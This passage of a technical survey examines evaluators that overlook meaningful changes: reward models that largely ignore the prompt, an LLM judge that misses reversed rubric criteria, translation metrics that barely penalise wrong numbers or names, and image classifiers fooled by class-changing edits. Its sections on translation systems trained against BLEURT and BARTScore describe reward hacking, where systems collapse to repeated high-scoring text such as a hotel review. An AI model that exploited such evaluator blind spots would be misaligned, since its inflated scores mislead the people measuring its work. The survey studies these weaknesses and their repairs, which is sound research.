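Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RRM*, trace the problem to the training pairs. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt and are normally on topic, so checking whether a response fits the prompt does little to predict which one people preferred. Length or formatting may help a lot with that prediction. If the preferred response is longer in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by always scoring the longer response higher, without using the prompt.

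Most responses in the training data appear under only one prompt, so the reward model doesn't have to give the same response different scores for different prompts. A function of the response alone, r(x, y) = g(y), could in principle fit every pair.

Liu and colleagues prove that preference data cannot always show whether people's preferences depend on a feature like length. Let S be how much better the first response meets the prompt than the second, and let A be the difference between them in a feature unrelated to the prompt. Suppose the log-odds of a person preferring the first response are 2S. If A equals S in every training pair, the formulas 2S, S + A and 2A predict the labels equally well, so training on those labels cannot distinguish the correct formula from the other two. The proof relies on this perfect correlation. In real datasets the correlation is weaker, so the labels contain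 some evidence against the wrong formulas.

Their repair adds pairs in which the prompt determines the label. Each prompt keeps its own two responses and gets four written for other prompts. Either of its own responses beats any of the other four, and those four tie with one another. Each original pair therefore produces fourteen new ones, eight with a winner and six ties. The ties discourage shortcuts such as favouring length, because a reward model that did so would wrongly score the longer of two irrelevant responses higher.

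With this data, the accuracy of a reward model based on Gemma 2 9B rose from 80.6% to 84.2% on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs. On AlpacaEval 2, a policy trained on this reward model's preferences had a length-corrected win rate of 52.5%, compared with 33.5% for a policy trained with the ordinary reward model. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) also reports that the method is effective. Neither benchmark tests the same response with several prompts, so the gains do not measure how much more the reward model relies on the prompt.

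### Removing the question

Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, tested four reward models that predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct. Such models learn from individual solutions labelled right or wrong, so training on pairs of responses to the same prompt cannot explain any insensitivity to the question. But each solution still normally appears with only one problem.

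The researchers measured how much the scores from the smallest reward model, a Skywork model with 1.5 billion parameters, changed when they altered the input. Removing the problem statement had little effect. Swapping in a different problem had a moderate effect, and replacing the problem's numbers with random ones had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. When they removed parts of the solutions, removing the second half of the steps often changed scores more than removing the first half, and leaving only the final answer changed them most.

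To measure the practical effect, Xu and colleagues had a policy write eight solutions to each problem and kept the highest-scoring one. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over four benchmarks. The Skywork models chose among solutions from a mathematics model that solved 64.4% without selection. The Llama models chose among solutions from a much weaker model, which solved 24.8%. One Llama model learned to score whole solutions (outcome) and the other to score each step (process).

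| Reward model | Full input | Problem removed | Wrong problem | First half of solution removed | Second half removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 66.2 | 66.0 | 65.2 | 65.5 | 64.2 |
| Skywork 7B | 66.7 | 65.8 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 64.3 |
| Llama 8B, outcome | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 | 32.2 | 32.6 |
| Llama 8B, process | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 | 30.8 | 29.7 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mostly check whether a solution is coherent and make little use of the problem. The Llama results support only part of that conclusion. The two Llama models kept 71% and 77% of the improvement from selection when the problem was removed, but none of it when they were given the wrong problem. A reward model that ignored the problem would have picked the same solutions in both conditions, so these models did use the problem when they had one.

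It is also reasonable for an evaluator to lose the improvement when the problem is substituted, because all eight solutions are then useless and none deserves a higher score than the others. The same applies when the numbers are altered, since this usually makes a correct solution wrong and should change its score. The Skywork results are harder to interpret because selection improved accuracy by only about two points to begin with.

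### When the answer reveals its question

Removing the problem may have so little effect simply because an evaluator can work out the question from the answer. A solution to a word problem usually repeats the quantities and states what it is calculating. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) builds on this possibility. It treats a response's embedding as the sum of a part that reflects the prompt's intention and a part that does not, and includes a decoder that maps from the response back to the prompt.

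If an evaluator gives an answer the same score after the question is deleted, it may be ignoring the question or inferring it from the answer. Pairing the answer with a different question can distinguish the two, because an evaluator that relied only on the answer would still give it the same score. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski developed a set of such substitutions, each with a different purpose.

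| Condition | What the evaluator receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Each response with its own prompt | The baseline |
| Generic | Each response with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." | How far scores still cluster by original prompt when that prompt is absent |
| Prompt only | Each prompt with the same stock reply | The effect of the prompt itself |
| Random | Each response with four unrelated prompts | The penalty for an unrelated question |
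| Near | Each response with the four most similar prompts in the dataset | The penalty for a similar question |
| Length-matched | Each response with four random prompts of about the same length | The penalty when prompt length stays the same |
| Related task | Each response with three related prompts that ask for something else | The penalty for a different request |
| Paraphrase | Each response with three rewordings of its prompt | Sensitivity to wording alone |

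They applied the protocol to six reward models with 7–8 billion parameters, using 1,038 responses from HelpSteer2, a dataset of human helpfulness ratings. The next table shows how far the average score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores. The near prompts are those with the most similar embeddings. The sub-question column comes from a smaller set of prompts and uses a question that covers only part of the original. The paraphrase column gives the average size of the change, whether up or down.

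| Reward model | Random | Near | Length-matched | Related task | Sub-question | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B | 3.16 | 3.04 | 3.14 | 2.16 | 1.15 | 0.18 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 3.60 | 3.31 | 3.62 | 2.55 | 1.26 | 0.23 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 1.09 | 1.16 | 1.06 | 1.08 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| ArmoRM 8B | 3.65 | 3.16 | 3.65 | 1.90 | 0.97 | 0.17 |
| URM 8B | 3.25 | 3.12 | 3.25 | 2.16 | 1.29 | 0.20 |
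| DPA 7B | 3.37 | 2.93 | 3.35 | 1.77 | 0.96 | 0.12 |

These reward models clearly respond to the question. Between 88% and 99% of responses scored higher with their own prompt than with any of the four random prompts, compared with 20% expected by chance. Prompt length does not explain the drop in scores with random prompts, since matching the length made almost no difference. Changed wording does not explain it either, since rewording the prompt changed scores far less than replacing it did.

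The prompt-only condition replaces the response with a stock reply to control for the arbitrary constants that weaken instruction consistency. The original prompt then beat the random ones only 19–21% of the time, as chance predicts, so the penalty for a random prompt depends on the match between response and prompt. When the alternatives were three related tasks, the original prompt beat them 43% of the time for DPA and 47% for Skywork Llama, compared with 25% by chance, so part of the penalty for related tasks comes from the prompts themselves.

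Another common measure, the share of score variation that lies between prompts, can be high even if a reward model never sees the prompt. Responses to the same prompt resemble one another, so their scores can cluster anyway. The share was 34–64% with the original prompts and still 44–59% in the generic condition, where every response had the same fixed instruction.

Scores are less sensitive to the prompt when the substitute is close to the original. When the substitute was a sub-question of the original, only 69–79% of responses scored higher with their own prompt. Some of these failures are defensible, because a full answer to a question is often a decent answer to part of it.

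*RMGAP* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by starting from four responses that differ in style and writing a separate prompt for each, so that each response is the right choice for its own prompt. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one. All four responses are on the same subject, so recognising the topic isn't enough to pick the right one. Skywork V2 Qwen3 8B, which almost always detected an unrelated prompt, averaged 70.0% on the benchmark, and the older Skywork Llama 8B averaged 64.7%.

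Some reward models still partly score the response on its own when the prompt is unrelated. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski estimated how much a response's score rises with its human rating, controlling for the rating of the other response to the same prompt. For Tülu 3, a rating one standard deviation higher went with a score 0.40 standard deviations higher under the original prompt and 0.31 higher under random prompts. For the other five models, the figure fell from 0.38–0.60 to 0.02–0.17. On an older set of ratings, Tülu 3's figure fell more, from 0.39 to 0.15.

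A developer who mistakenly omits the special marker at the end of a response can also make a reward model much less sensitive to the question. Five of the six models normally receive this marker. When the researchers left it out, the penalty for swapping in a random prompt fell from 3.16 to 0.51 standard deviations for Skywork V2 and from 3.25 to 0.28 for URM. These models probably compute their score at the last token, and in training that token was always the marker.

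The protocol also tests the explanation based on shared prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used the Bradley–Terry loss to train reward models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters on 6,667 ordinary preference pairs. Although both responses in every pair shared a prompt, 91% of responses scored highest with their own prompt under the smaller model and 95% under the larger one. Shared prompts thus allow a reward model to ignore the question but do not force it to, perhaps because a pretrained language model already represents whether a response fits its prompt. Training the models to predict the human ratings directly instead increased the penalty for a random prompt from 1.88 to 2.51 standard deviations for the smaller model and from 2.00 to 2.75 for the larger.

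These results look far better than those of Shen and colleagues, but the tests differ in difficulty. Random prompts are easier to tell apart than instructions chosen for their similarity, and even the nearest prompts in a small, varied dataset may not be very similar. The 2023 reward models also started from an older language model.

### Reversing the rubric

Reversing a rubric criterion is a good way to test whether a judge uses it. A judge may be able to infer the question from the answer, but it can't infer whether the rubric rewards or penalises what the answer contains. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, ran this test on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a health benchmark with criteria written by clinicians. A language model, Mistral 7B, rewrote the criteria to mean the opposite, and the researchers checked the results by hand. The conversation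 and the response stayed the same, so the verdict should have changed every time.

Qwen2.5 7B's verdict changed as expected in 16.8% of pairs when Gemma 7B had written the responses and in 32.2% when Llama 3.1 8B had. The judge was the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the responses.

Nearly all the unchanged verdicts were negative. The judge marked both the original and the reversed criterion as not met in 82.4% of pairs for Gemma and 64.7% for Llama, and both as met in only 0.8% and 3.1%. The judge may tend to answer "not met" whatever the criterion, or some reversed criteria may not have been exact opposites. If the original requires the response to recommend seeing a specialist and the reversed version requires it to advise against doing so, a response that never mentions specialists fails both. Bagaria and colleagues checked the criteria by hand to confirm that the meaning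 had been reversed, but a response can still fail both versions of a criterion that passes this check.

A second experiment kept the criterion and changed the response. Mistral 7B wrote one response to meet each criterion and another to violate it, which gave 493 usable pairs. The judge gave the correct verdict on both responses in 37.7% of pairs and got both wrong in 17.8%. It accepted both in 21.7% and rejected both in 22.7%. Counting these ties as half correct gives an AUROC of 0.60, not far above guessing. The judge accepted both responses almost as often as it rejected both, so a general tendency to answer "not met" cannot explain this result. Some responses may not have met or violated the criterion as intended, so the judge's performance could be somewhat better than these figures suggest.

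Bagaria and colleagues also trained a small classifier to predict the judge's verdict from the criterion alone. Its balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on "met" and "not met" verdicts, was 80–88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Some criteria are much harder to meet than others, so even a perfect judge's verdicts would be partly predictable from the criterion. The result therefore does not prove that the judge ignored the response.

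All three experiments used one small judge, and larger judges may follow a rubric more closely. *Omni-Reward* (2025) found a related weakness in GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers first recorded which response each model preferred without a stated criterion. They then supplied a criterion and compared accuracy on pairs where the correct choice matched that preference with accuracy on pairs where it did not. Accuracy was 26% lower on the conflicting pairs for GPT-4o-mini and 19% lower for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Part of the drop may arise because the conflicting group also contains pairs that are hard for a model under any criterion.

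## Translation metrics that overlook wrong numbers and names

Neural metrics for machine translation agree with human ratings better than older word-counting metrics, but some barely lower the score when a translation contains a wrong number or a misspelt name. This is another form of excessive invariance, because changing one digit can make a sentence false while nearly all of its wording stays the same.

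### How a neural metric scores a translation

The older metrics compare a translation with a reference, usually a human translation of the same source. BLEU counts shared sequences of words, and chrF counts shared sequences of characters. BLEU penalizes a synonym as much as a word with the opposite meaning.

COMET uses a pretrained multilingual language model to turn the source s, the translation h and the reference r into embeddings. A further network f then computes the score. In the notation of *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026),

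COMET(s, h, r) = f(enc(s), enc(h), enc(r)).

COMET learns from ratings that people gave to machine translations at WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation (Zouhar, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET*). BLEURT also learns from human ratings but takes only the translation and the reference as input. COMETKiwi, a variant of COMET, takes the source and the translation as input, without a reference.

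COMET depends much more on the reference than on the source. *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* (2026) reports an average score of 0.88 on 6,902 examples. Substituting a mismatched source lowered the average to 0.84. Substituting a mismatched reference lowered it to 0.45, even though the translation still matched its source.

### Choosing the candidate most like the others

A translation system assigns a probability to every possible translation of a sentence. The usual way to pick one, beam search, looks for a translation with a very high probability. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding instead samples a set of candidates, scores each one with the other candidates as references, and picks the one with the highest average:

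y* = argmax_{h ∈ C} (1/|C|) Σ_{h′ ∈ C} u(x, h, h′),

where x is the source, C is the set of candidates and u is the metric. The method assumes that a translation resembling many plausible translations is probably a good one.

Suppose a German sentence reports that a musician called Green left a band in 1970, and the system samples three translations:

- A: "Green left the band in 1970, just three years after its founding."
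- B: "In 1970, only three years after it was formed, Green quit the group."
- C: "Green left the band in 1980, only three years after it was formed."

An invented metric starts at 0.90 and subtracts points for differences in wording: 0.10 between A and B, 0.04 between A and C, and 0.05 between B and C. It also subtracts a fixed amount if the dates differ. The table gives each candidate's average score against the other two.

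| Candidate | Different date costs 0.02 | Different date costs 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A (1970) | 0.820 | 0.730 |
| B (1970) | 0.815 | 0.725 |
| C (1980) | 0.835 | 0.655 |

C ranks first with the small penalty, despite its wrong date, because it shares phrases with both of the others. It ranks last with the large penalty.

### Errors that COMET let through

*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (2022) used this method to look for errors that COMET misses. Amrhein and Sennrich trained one translation model for each direction between English and German and sampled 100 candidates for each of about 1,000 news sentences per direction. In one case, the translation selected with COMET had 1980 instead of 1970, much as in the example. In another, it misspelled President Tebboune's name as "Tebboene".

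To measure such errors, a program compared the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and people's names with those in a human reference. The table gives F1 scores in percent, which fall when a translation omits an item or adds a wrong one. The 2020 version of COMET learned to predict overall quality ratings, while the 2021 version learned to predict scores calculated from the errors annotators marked.

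| Translation | Numbers, German to English | Numbers, English to German | Names, German to English | Names, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation | 94.8 | 95.7 | 73.7 | 77.7 |
| Beam search | 95.9 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| MBR with BLEU | 93.9 | 91.4 | 65.1 | 62.5 |
| MBR with chrF++ | 91.2 | 93.4 | 67.6 | 62.4 |
| MBR with COMET 2020 | 90.3 | 89.1 | 65.3 | 54.2 |
| MBR with COMET 2021 | 82.4 | 77.1 | 58.2 | 53.3 |
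| MBR with COMET 2020, retrained | 92.7 | 90.2 | 66.5 | 60.5 |

The program also flagged valid changes, such as "15:00" for "3 pm", so Amrhein and Sennrich checked the flagged numbers by hand. The rate of genuine errors was 4.4% with BLEU, 4.6% with chrF++, 7.2% with COMET 2020 and 16.6% with COMET 2021. The results for names are less certain because even the second human translation scored only 74–78%. COMET 2020 did no worse than BLEU on names in translations into English.

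Beam search got fewer numbers wrong than any other automatic method. Random samples contain more mistakes, and COMET failed to filter them out. COMET's weakness may therefore matter less when it evaluates systems that rarely get a number wrong.

### How little a wrong digit costs

Amrhein and Sennrich then changed one item at a time in a human translation and measured how much its average score against the same 100 samples fell. The table gives the results for COMET 2020, whose scores had no fixed range. For comparison, replacing the translation with an unrelated sentence lowered the score by 1.28 for translations into English and 1.56 for translations into German.

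| Change | Number | Name | Random noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| One character replaced, German to English | −0.024 | −0.056 | −0.270 |
| Whole item replaced, German to English | −0.064 | −0.122 | −0.320 |
| One character replaced, English to German | −0.011 | −0.064 | −0.180 |
| Whole item replaced, English to German | −0.040 | −0.103 | −0.347 |

A changed letter usually turns a noun into a non-word, while a changed digit leaves a valid number, so the first and third rows partly compare spelling errors with factual errors. But replacing a whole noun with another noun lowered the score five to nine times as much as replacing a whole number.

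The COMET scores of two correct human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, more than the average penalty for any change to a number. A translation with a wrong number can therefore score above a correct one if the rest of its wording scores higher. An earlier WMT test found little wrong because COMET mostly scored a correct translation above one with swapped numbers. A small penalty is enough for that when the number is the only difference, but real candidates differ in many ways at once.

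The penalties stayed in the same order when the researchers scored altered beam-search translations against two human references, so the noisy samples were not the cause. The average penalties rose to 0.068 for numbers, 0.123 for names and 0.360 for nouns. BLEU and chrF, by contrast, were more sensitive to numbers and names than to random nouns.

### Why retraining only partly helped

COMET might have been insensitive to wrong numbers and names because its training data contained too few of them. Amrhein and Sennrich therefore added about 61,000 synthetic examples to the original 640,000. They took machine translations with human ratings, corrupted a number or a name in each, and lowered the standardised rating by 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8.

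Only the largest penalty made COMET more sensitive to several kinds of number and name errors than to the same changes in nouns. Replacing a single digit still lowered the score much less than replacing a letter in a noun. Selecting translations with the retrained metric produced fewer errors, but the better of the two string metrics still scored higher in every column of the F1 table, and adding more synthetic data did not help.

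Amrhein and Sennrich suggest that the pretrained language model inside COMET produces very similar embeddings for different numbers and for different rare names, and that these are hard to separate in later training. They did not test this directly. The human ratings may also contribute to the problem, since annotators may not always have penalised wrong numbers.

Retraining changed COMET's average correlation with human rankings of translation systems by no more than 0.006. A developer who relied on that benchmark would have had little reason to notice that COMET was insensitive to wrong numbers and names, or that retraining had partly fixed the problem.

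### Training a translation system on the metric

Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, put metrics under more pressure by training translation systems on them. The systems first learned from human translations in the usual way. The researchers then applied minimum risk training, which minimises the expected loss

R(θ) = Σ_{(x, y)} Σ_ŷ P(ŷ | x; θ) Δ(ŷ, y).

x is a source sentence, y is its reference translation, and ŷ is a candidate translation. P is the probability that the system with weights θ assigns to ŷ, and Δ is a loss that falls as the metric's score rises. Training therefore makes high-scoring candidates more likely. Beam search generated twelve candidates per sentence.

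The experiments covered translation between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish. Besides BLEU, BLEURT and COMET, the researchers tested BERTScore, which matches word embeddings; BARTScore, which uses the probability that a language model assigns to a text; and UniTE, a trained metric similar to COMET. The table shows how much scores had changed for English-to-German translation when the target metric peaked. COMET scores can be negative, so they can fall by more than 100%.

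| Metric used for training | Change in that metric | Change in BLEU | Change in COMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, without the source | +19.1% | −31.7% | +2.7% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −574% |

The system trained on BLEURT had largely stopped translating. For 689 of the 3,003 test sentences, it produced the same German text praising a hotel's location and staff, and for another 386 it produced a nearly identical text. Together, the two texts made up 36% of its output. BLEURT gave the hotel review a score of 0.87 against the reference "123" and 0.90 against the reference "a". Yan and colleagues call such texts universal translations because they score highly whatever the reference is. BLEURT does not take the source sentence as input, so a mismatch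 with the source cannot lower the score either.

BLEURT failed in this way when the target language was German or Chinese, and scores on other metrics also fell when it was Finnish. Training into English remained stable. Training with BARTScore caused damage in all six translation directions, and the most frequent German-to-English outputs were the word "Mallorca!" repeated.

The hotel review probably came from the training data. The English–German corpus contains many similar reviews, so the system could easily produce one. BLEURT's training data also drew on translation corpora. For BARTScore, the likely cause is that language models predict repetitive text easily and so assign it a high probability.

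Yan and colleagues tested two repairs for the English–German system. They first mixed minimum risk training with the ordinary loss for reproducing the human translation token by token:

L = λ L_MRT + (1 − λ) L_NLL.

With λ at 0.4 or 0.6, BLEU and BERTScore stayed stable while the trained metrics improved. Training on BLEURT and BERTScore together prevented the collapse, and training on BLEURT and COMET together raised both COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%.

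The entropy of the outputs confirms that the repetition had stopped. It was 6.58 for the system trained on BLEURT alone, equivalent to choosing among about 96 equally common sentences. Training on either pair of metrics gave 11.55, the same as for the human translations and the value expected when all 3,003 outputs are different. These repairs constrain the translation system but don't change BLEURT, which would still give the hotel review a high score. The evidence that quality improved also comes from other metrics, which may miss the same errors.

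### Selection and training as two strengths of pressure

MBR decoding leaves the translation system unchanged, so it can only select errors that already occur among the samples. A hotel review is unlikely to appear among 100 translations of a news sentence. MBR decoding therefore exposed a local weakness in COMET, which scored an otherwise reasonable translation with a wrong number above one with the correct number.

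Minimum risk training updates the system at every step and draws the next candidates from the updated system. A text that scores well by accident becomes more common, appears as a candidate for more sentences and is reinforced again. BLEURT scores peaked after 5,750 steps for English to German and 3,500 for English to Chinese, but after 100 to 550 steps in the three directions into English, where no collapse occurred. Such collapse is an extreme case of over-optimisation, which also occurs when language models are trained with reward models.

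The two experiments used different translation systems and versions of COMET, so comparing them does not show how much more damage training does. Yan and colleagues also did not count wrong numbers or names, so the system they trained on COMET may have made more of these errors even though it avoided collapse.

### What newer evaluations show

Translation metrics still had trouble with names in 2025. That year SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, ran a task on translating sentences with named entities such as people, places and titles. *HausaNLP at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025) tested three approaches that got similar COMET scores, although the one based on Google's Gemini translated the names better. According to *Team ACK at SemEval-2025 Task 2* (2025), BLEU and COMET miss such differences because a name is only a small part of a sentence.

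The organisers also measured the share of entities that a system translated correctly. They combined this with COMET using a harmonic mean, which keeps a poor result for names visible in the combined score. A system with 90% on COMET and 30% on entities would get 45%, compared with 60% under an ordinary average.

COMET can miss much larger failures as well. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) examined LLM translations of the ancient physician Galen. Human scores for two disastrously translated passages were 56.7 points below those for the rest, while COMET scores were 4.8% lower. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, found that automatic scores mostly matched human ratings, but the metrics did not give key words the same weight as people do, and some translations with crucial errors scored much higher than expected.

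A translation in the wrong language can also score well. Zouhar and colleagues found that the 2022 version of COMET gave a system's Ukrainian translations an average score of 0.832. When they substituted the same system's Russian translations, it dropped only to 0.807, far above the 0.472 for random Ukrainian sentences. They recommend checking the language with a separate program and using a string metric alongside COMET.

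They also found that a technical shortcut, running COMET with 8-bit integers on an ordinary processor, raised the average score for English to German from 0.822 to 0.852. But the share of system pairs that COMET ranked in the same order as people did fell from 88.5% to 38.5%. Using 16-bit numbers caused no such loss.

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics and LLM judges with human ratings. The table's system-level figures measure how well each evaluator ordered pairs of translation systems, accounting for how certain each difference was. The segment-level figures measure how well each evaluator ordered translations of the same passage. All figures are averages over 14 language pairs. The last column omits translation systems that developers had probably tuned on metrics.

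| Evaluator | What it reads besides the translation | System level | Segment level | System level, untuned systems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | Source | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.840 |
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | Source and reference | 0.846 | 0.549 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 (word embeddings) | Reference | 0.791 | 0.558 | 0.789 |
| chrF | Reference | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | Source and reference | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.770 |
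| Sentinel-cand | Nothing | 0.572 | 0.494 | 0.684 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | Source | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.551 |

LLM judges ranked systems best, but simple comparisons with a reference were better at ranking individual translations. Sentinel-cand takes only the translation as input, so it cannot check whether a number or name matches the source. It still ranked individual translations slightly better than GPT-4.1 and COMETKiwi did, which suggests that a metric can do fairly well on this test without checking accuracy.

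COMET's system-level result improved from 0.709 to 0.770 when the tuned systems were excluded, while chrF's barely changed. Developers had evidently used COMET or similar metrics to improve their systems, which made the metrics less reliable for evaluating them. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* that automatic scores may favour systems that use MBR decoding or choose among candidates with a metric.

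Lavie and colleagues also tested whether metrics could detect catastrophic translations, which people had rated below 10 out of 100. In Serbian, many of these used Latin script where the task required Cyrillic. With the best cut-off for each evaluator, F1 was 86% for a second human annotator, 73% for Claude 4, 42% for COMET-22 and 17% for chrF. A string metric is therefore a weak safeguard here, and a separate check of language and script is safer. The 2025 challenge sets also found that metrics were still susceptible to fluent text with irrelevant content, the same broad weakness as in the hotel review.

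*CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that even small open LLM judges, with fewer than 30 billion parameters, agree with human rankings of translation systems more closely than traditional neural metrics do.

### When most translations are good

*Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (2024) examined translations with no errors or only minor ones. Metrics were poor at ranking different translations of the same source, especially when all of them were this good. They also underrated good translations and overrated worse ones.

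WMT25 does not settle whether newer evaluators have overcome this problem, because its organisers made the systems easier to tell apart. They chose difficult source texts and had people rate only the half of those texts whose translations differed most.

Some metrics did worse when machine translations were as good as the human reference. For English to Russian, English to Chinese and Czech to German, people ranked the reference around the middle of the field. Lavie and colleagues compared these language pairs with five in which the reference came first. The system-level results of BLEU, chrF and the embedding metrics were 0.14–0.16 lower where the reference was mediocre, while those of COMET-22 and GPT-4.1 were only 0.04 and 0.03 lower. Some of the difference may come from the languages, but a metric that rewards similarity to the reference will penalise a translation that improves on it.

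Small differences in metric scores also call for caution, even when they are statistically significant. For COMET-22, a gap of 0.0041 between two systems was usually enough for significance on the metric's own scores. The gap had to be about four times as large, 0.017, for an 80% chance that human ratings would also differ significantly.

Better references might help, but WMT (2026) announced that any references for its 2026 evaluation task would be machine translations, either edited by people or selected and checked automatically. If a wrong number survives in such a reference, a metric that relies mainly on the reference may penalise a translation with the correct number.

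## Image classifiers that ignore changes of class

Excessive invariance is easier to define for images than for rubrics or translations, because people usually agree on whether an altered picture still shows a dog. Write D(x) for the label a classifier gives to image x, and o(x) for the label a person would give. The classifier is excessively invariant if someone can alter x into an image x* for which

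o(x*) ≠ o(x) but D(x*) = D(x).

Excessive sensitivity is the better-known failure. Noise too faint to see doesn't change the label a person gives an image, so o(x*) = o(x), but it may change the classifier's label, so that D(x*) ≠ D(x). Researchers call inputs built to cause either failure adversarial examples.

### Changing the picture without changing the scores

An ordinary network discards information at each layer, so it is hard to work out which changes to an image would leave its output unchanged. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, solved this problem with an invertible network F, which can be run backwards to recover the image exactly. F converts the values in an image into an equal number of outputs. A small part of these, z_s, contains one score per class and determines the label, while the rest, z_n, have no effect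 on it. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, F had an error rate of 29.5%, similar to the 28.7% and 30.4% of two ordinary networks.

The researchers took z_s from one image and z_n from another and ran the network backwards:

x* = F⁻¹(z_s, z_n).

The resulting image looked like the one that supplied z_n, but the classifier gave it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the other image. The same method turned handwritten digits from MNIST into other digits. A slower, approximate version worked on an ordinary network, ResNet-152, so the failure is not specific to invertible networks. These images are artificial, and some contained coloured artefacts, which helps explain why a test on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal the problem.

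A classifier can have perfect test accuracy and still miss a change of class. In one example, the task is to tell which of two concentric high-dimensional spheres a point lies on. A classifier that leaves out the last coordinate when computing the point's distance from the centre can still classify every test point correctly. Changing only that coordinate can then move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one without changing the classifier's output.

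Jacobsen and colleagues trace the problem to cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is −log of the probability given to the correct class. Let I(y; z) be the mutual information between the label y and some numbers z, a measure of how much z reveals about y. Since the network preserves all the information in the image,

I(y; x) = I(y; z_s) + I(y; z_n | z_s).

Cross-entropy raises the first term on the right. Once a few cues in z_s predict the label, the loss does not push the network to use other cues, which can remain in z_n. On MNIST, z_n contained enough information to identify nearly every digit, even though the decision ignored it. A separate classifier given only z_n had an error rate of 0.34%, slightly below the 0.39% from z_s.

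Their alternative loss adds a second classifier that learns to predict the label from z_n, and trains the network to make that classifier fail. A further term pushes z_s and z_n toward independence. They prove that if z_n contains no information about the label, z_s keeps all the information about the label available after a shift in the data. The proof assumes that the shift does not make z_n informative, either alone or in combination with z_s.

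With this loss, swapping z_n changed a digit's style but not its identity. The second classifier's error rose to 27.7%. Guessing would give about 90%, so z_n still contained a good deal of class information. In a harder test, each training image had an extra pixel whose position revealed the digit, and the test images had no such pixel. The invertible network's error was 57.1% with cross-entropy and 34.7% with the new loss. When background textures revealed the digit during training but were random in the test, the new loss reduced the error from 73.7% to 60.0%.

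### Training for stability can hide a real change

Adversarial training, the usual defence against excessive sensitivity, teaches a classifier to keep its label when an image changes by at most a fixed distance ε. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) tested whether this training makes classifiers miss real changes of class.

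For each of 100 MNIST digits, a program searched for a similar image of a different digit, allowing small rotations and shifts, and changed the original to look more like it. One version of the program changed as few pixels as possible, about 26 on average. Another could change every pixel, but by no more than 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under each type of limit.

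Forty people then labelled the images, mixed with unmodified digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label. The program succeeded on 55% of images when it changed few pixels, 21% with the limit of 0.3 and 37% with the limit of 0.4. Alterations made by hand within the 0.4 limit succeeded 88% of the time.

The table shows how often classifiers agreed with the new human label on images that people saw as a different digit.

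| Classifier | Few pixels changed | All pixels, up to 0.3 | All pixels, up to 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 80% | 33% | 51% |
| Defence against changes to a few pixels | 38% | 19% | 27% |
| Adversarial training, each pixel up to 0.3 | 56% | 0% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, Euclidean distance up to 2 | 27% | 5% | 19% |

All four classifiers had 99% accuracy on unmodified digits. Two other defences also did worse than the undefended network in every column. The samples are small, with about 21 images in the middle column, and some of the changes were larger than the defence was designed to withstand. But when the researchers trained networks with different values of ε, those trained with larger values agreed with people less often. Adding rotated and shifted digits to the training data helped, though networks trained with a large ε still did worse than an undefended one.

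Mathematical guarantees do not prevent the problem. Another group had proved that its classifier would keep the correct label on at least 87% of test digits under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the program's 100 images within that limit, the classifier's label matched the original label 96% of the time but matched the label people gave only 63% of the time. On the hand-made images, it matched people's label 12% of the time. The proof is correct, but it assumes that the original label is still right even after the digit has changed.

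### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a classifier must tell ice from water by temperature. The true boundary is 0 °C, and every training and test example is either ice at −1 °C or water at 3 °C. Any cut-off t between those temperatures gives perfect accuracy. If the verdict must also stay the same within ε degrees of each example, the cut-off has to satisfy

−1 + ε ≤ t ≤ 3 − ε.

| ε | Permitted cut-offs | Errors |
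|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 to 2.5 | A cut-off of −0.4 labels ice at −0.2 °C as water |
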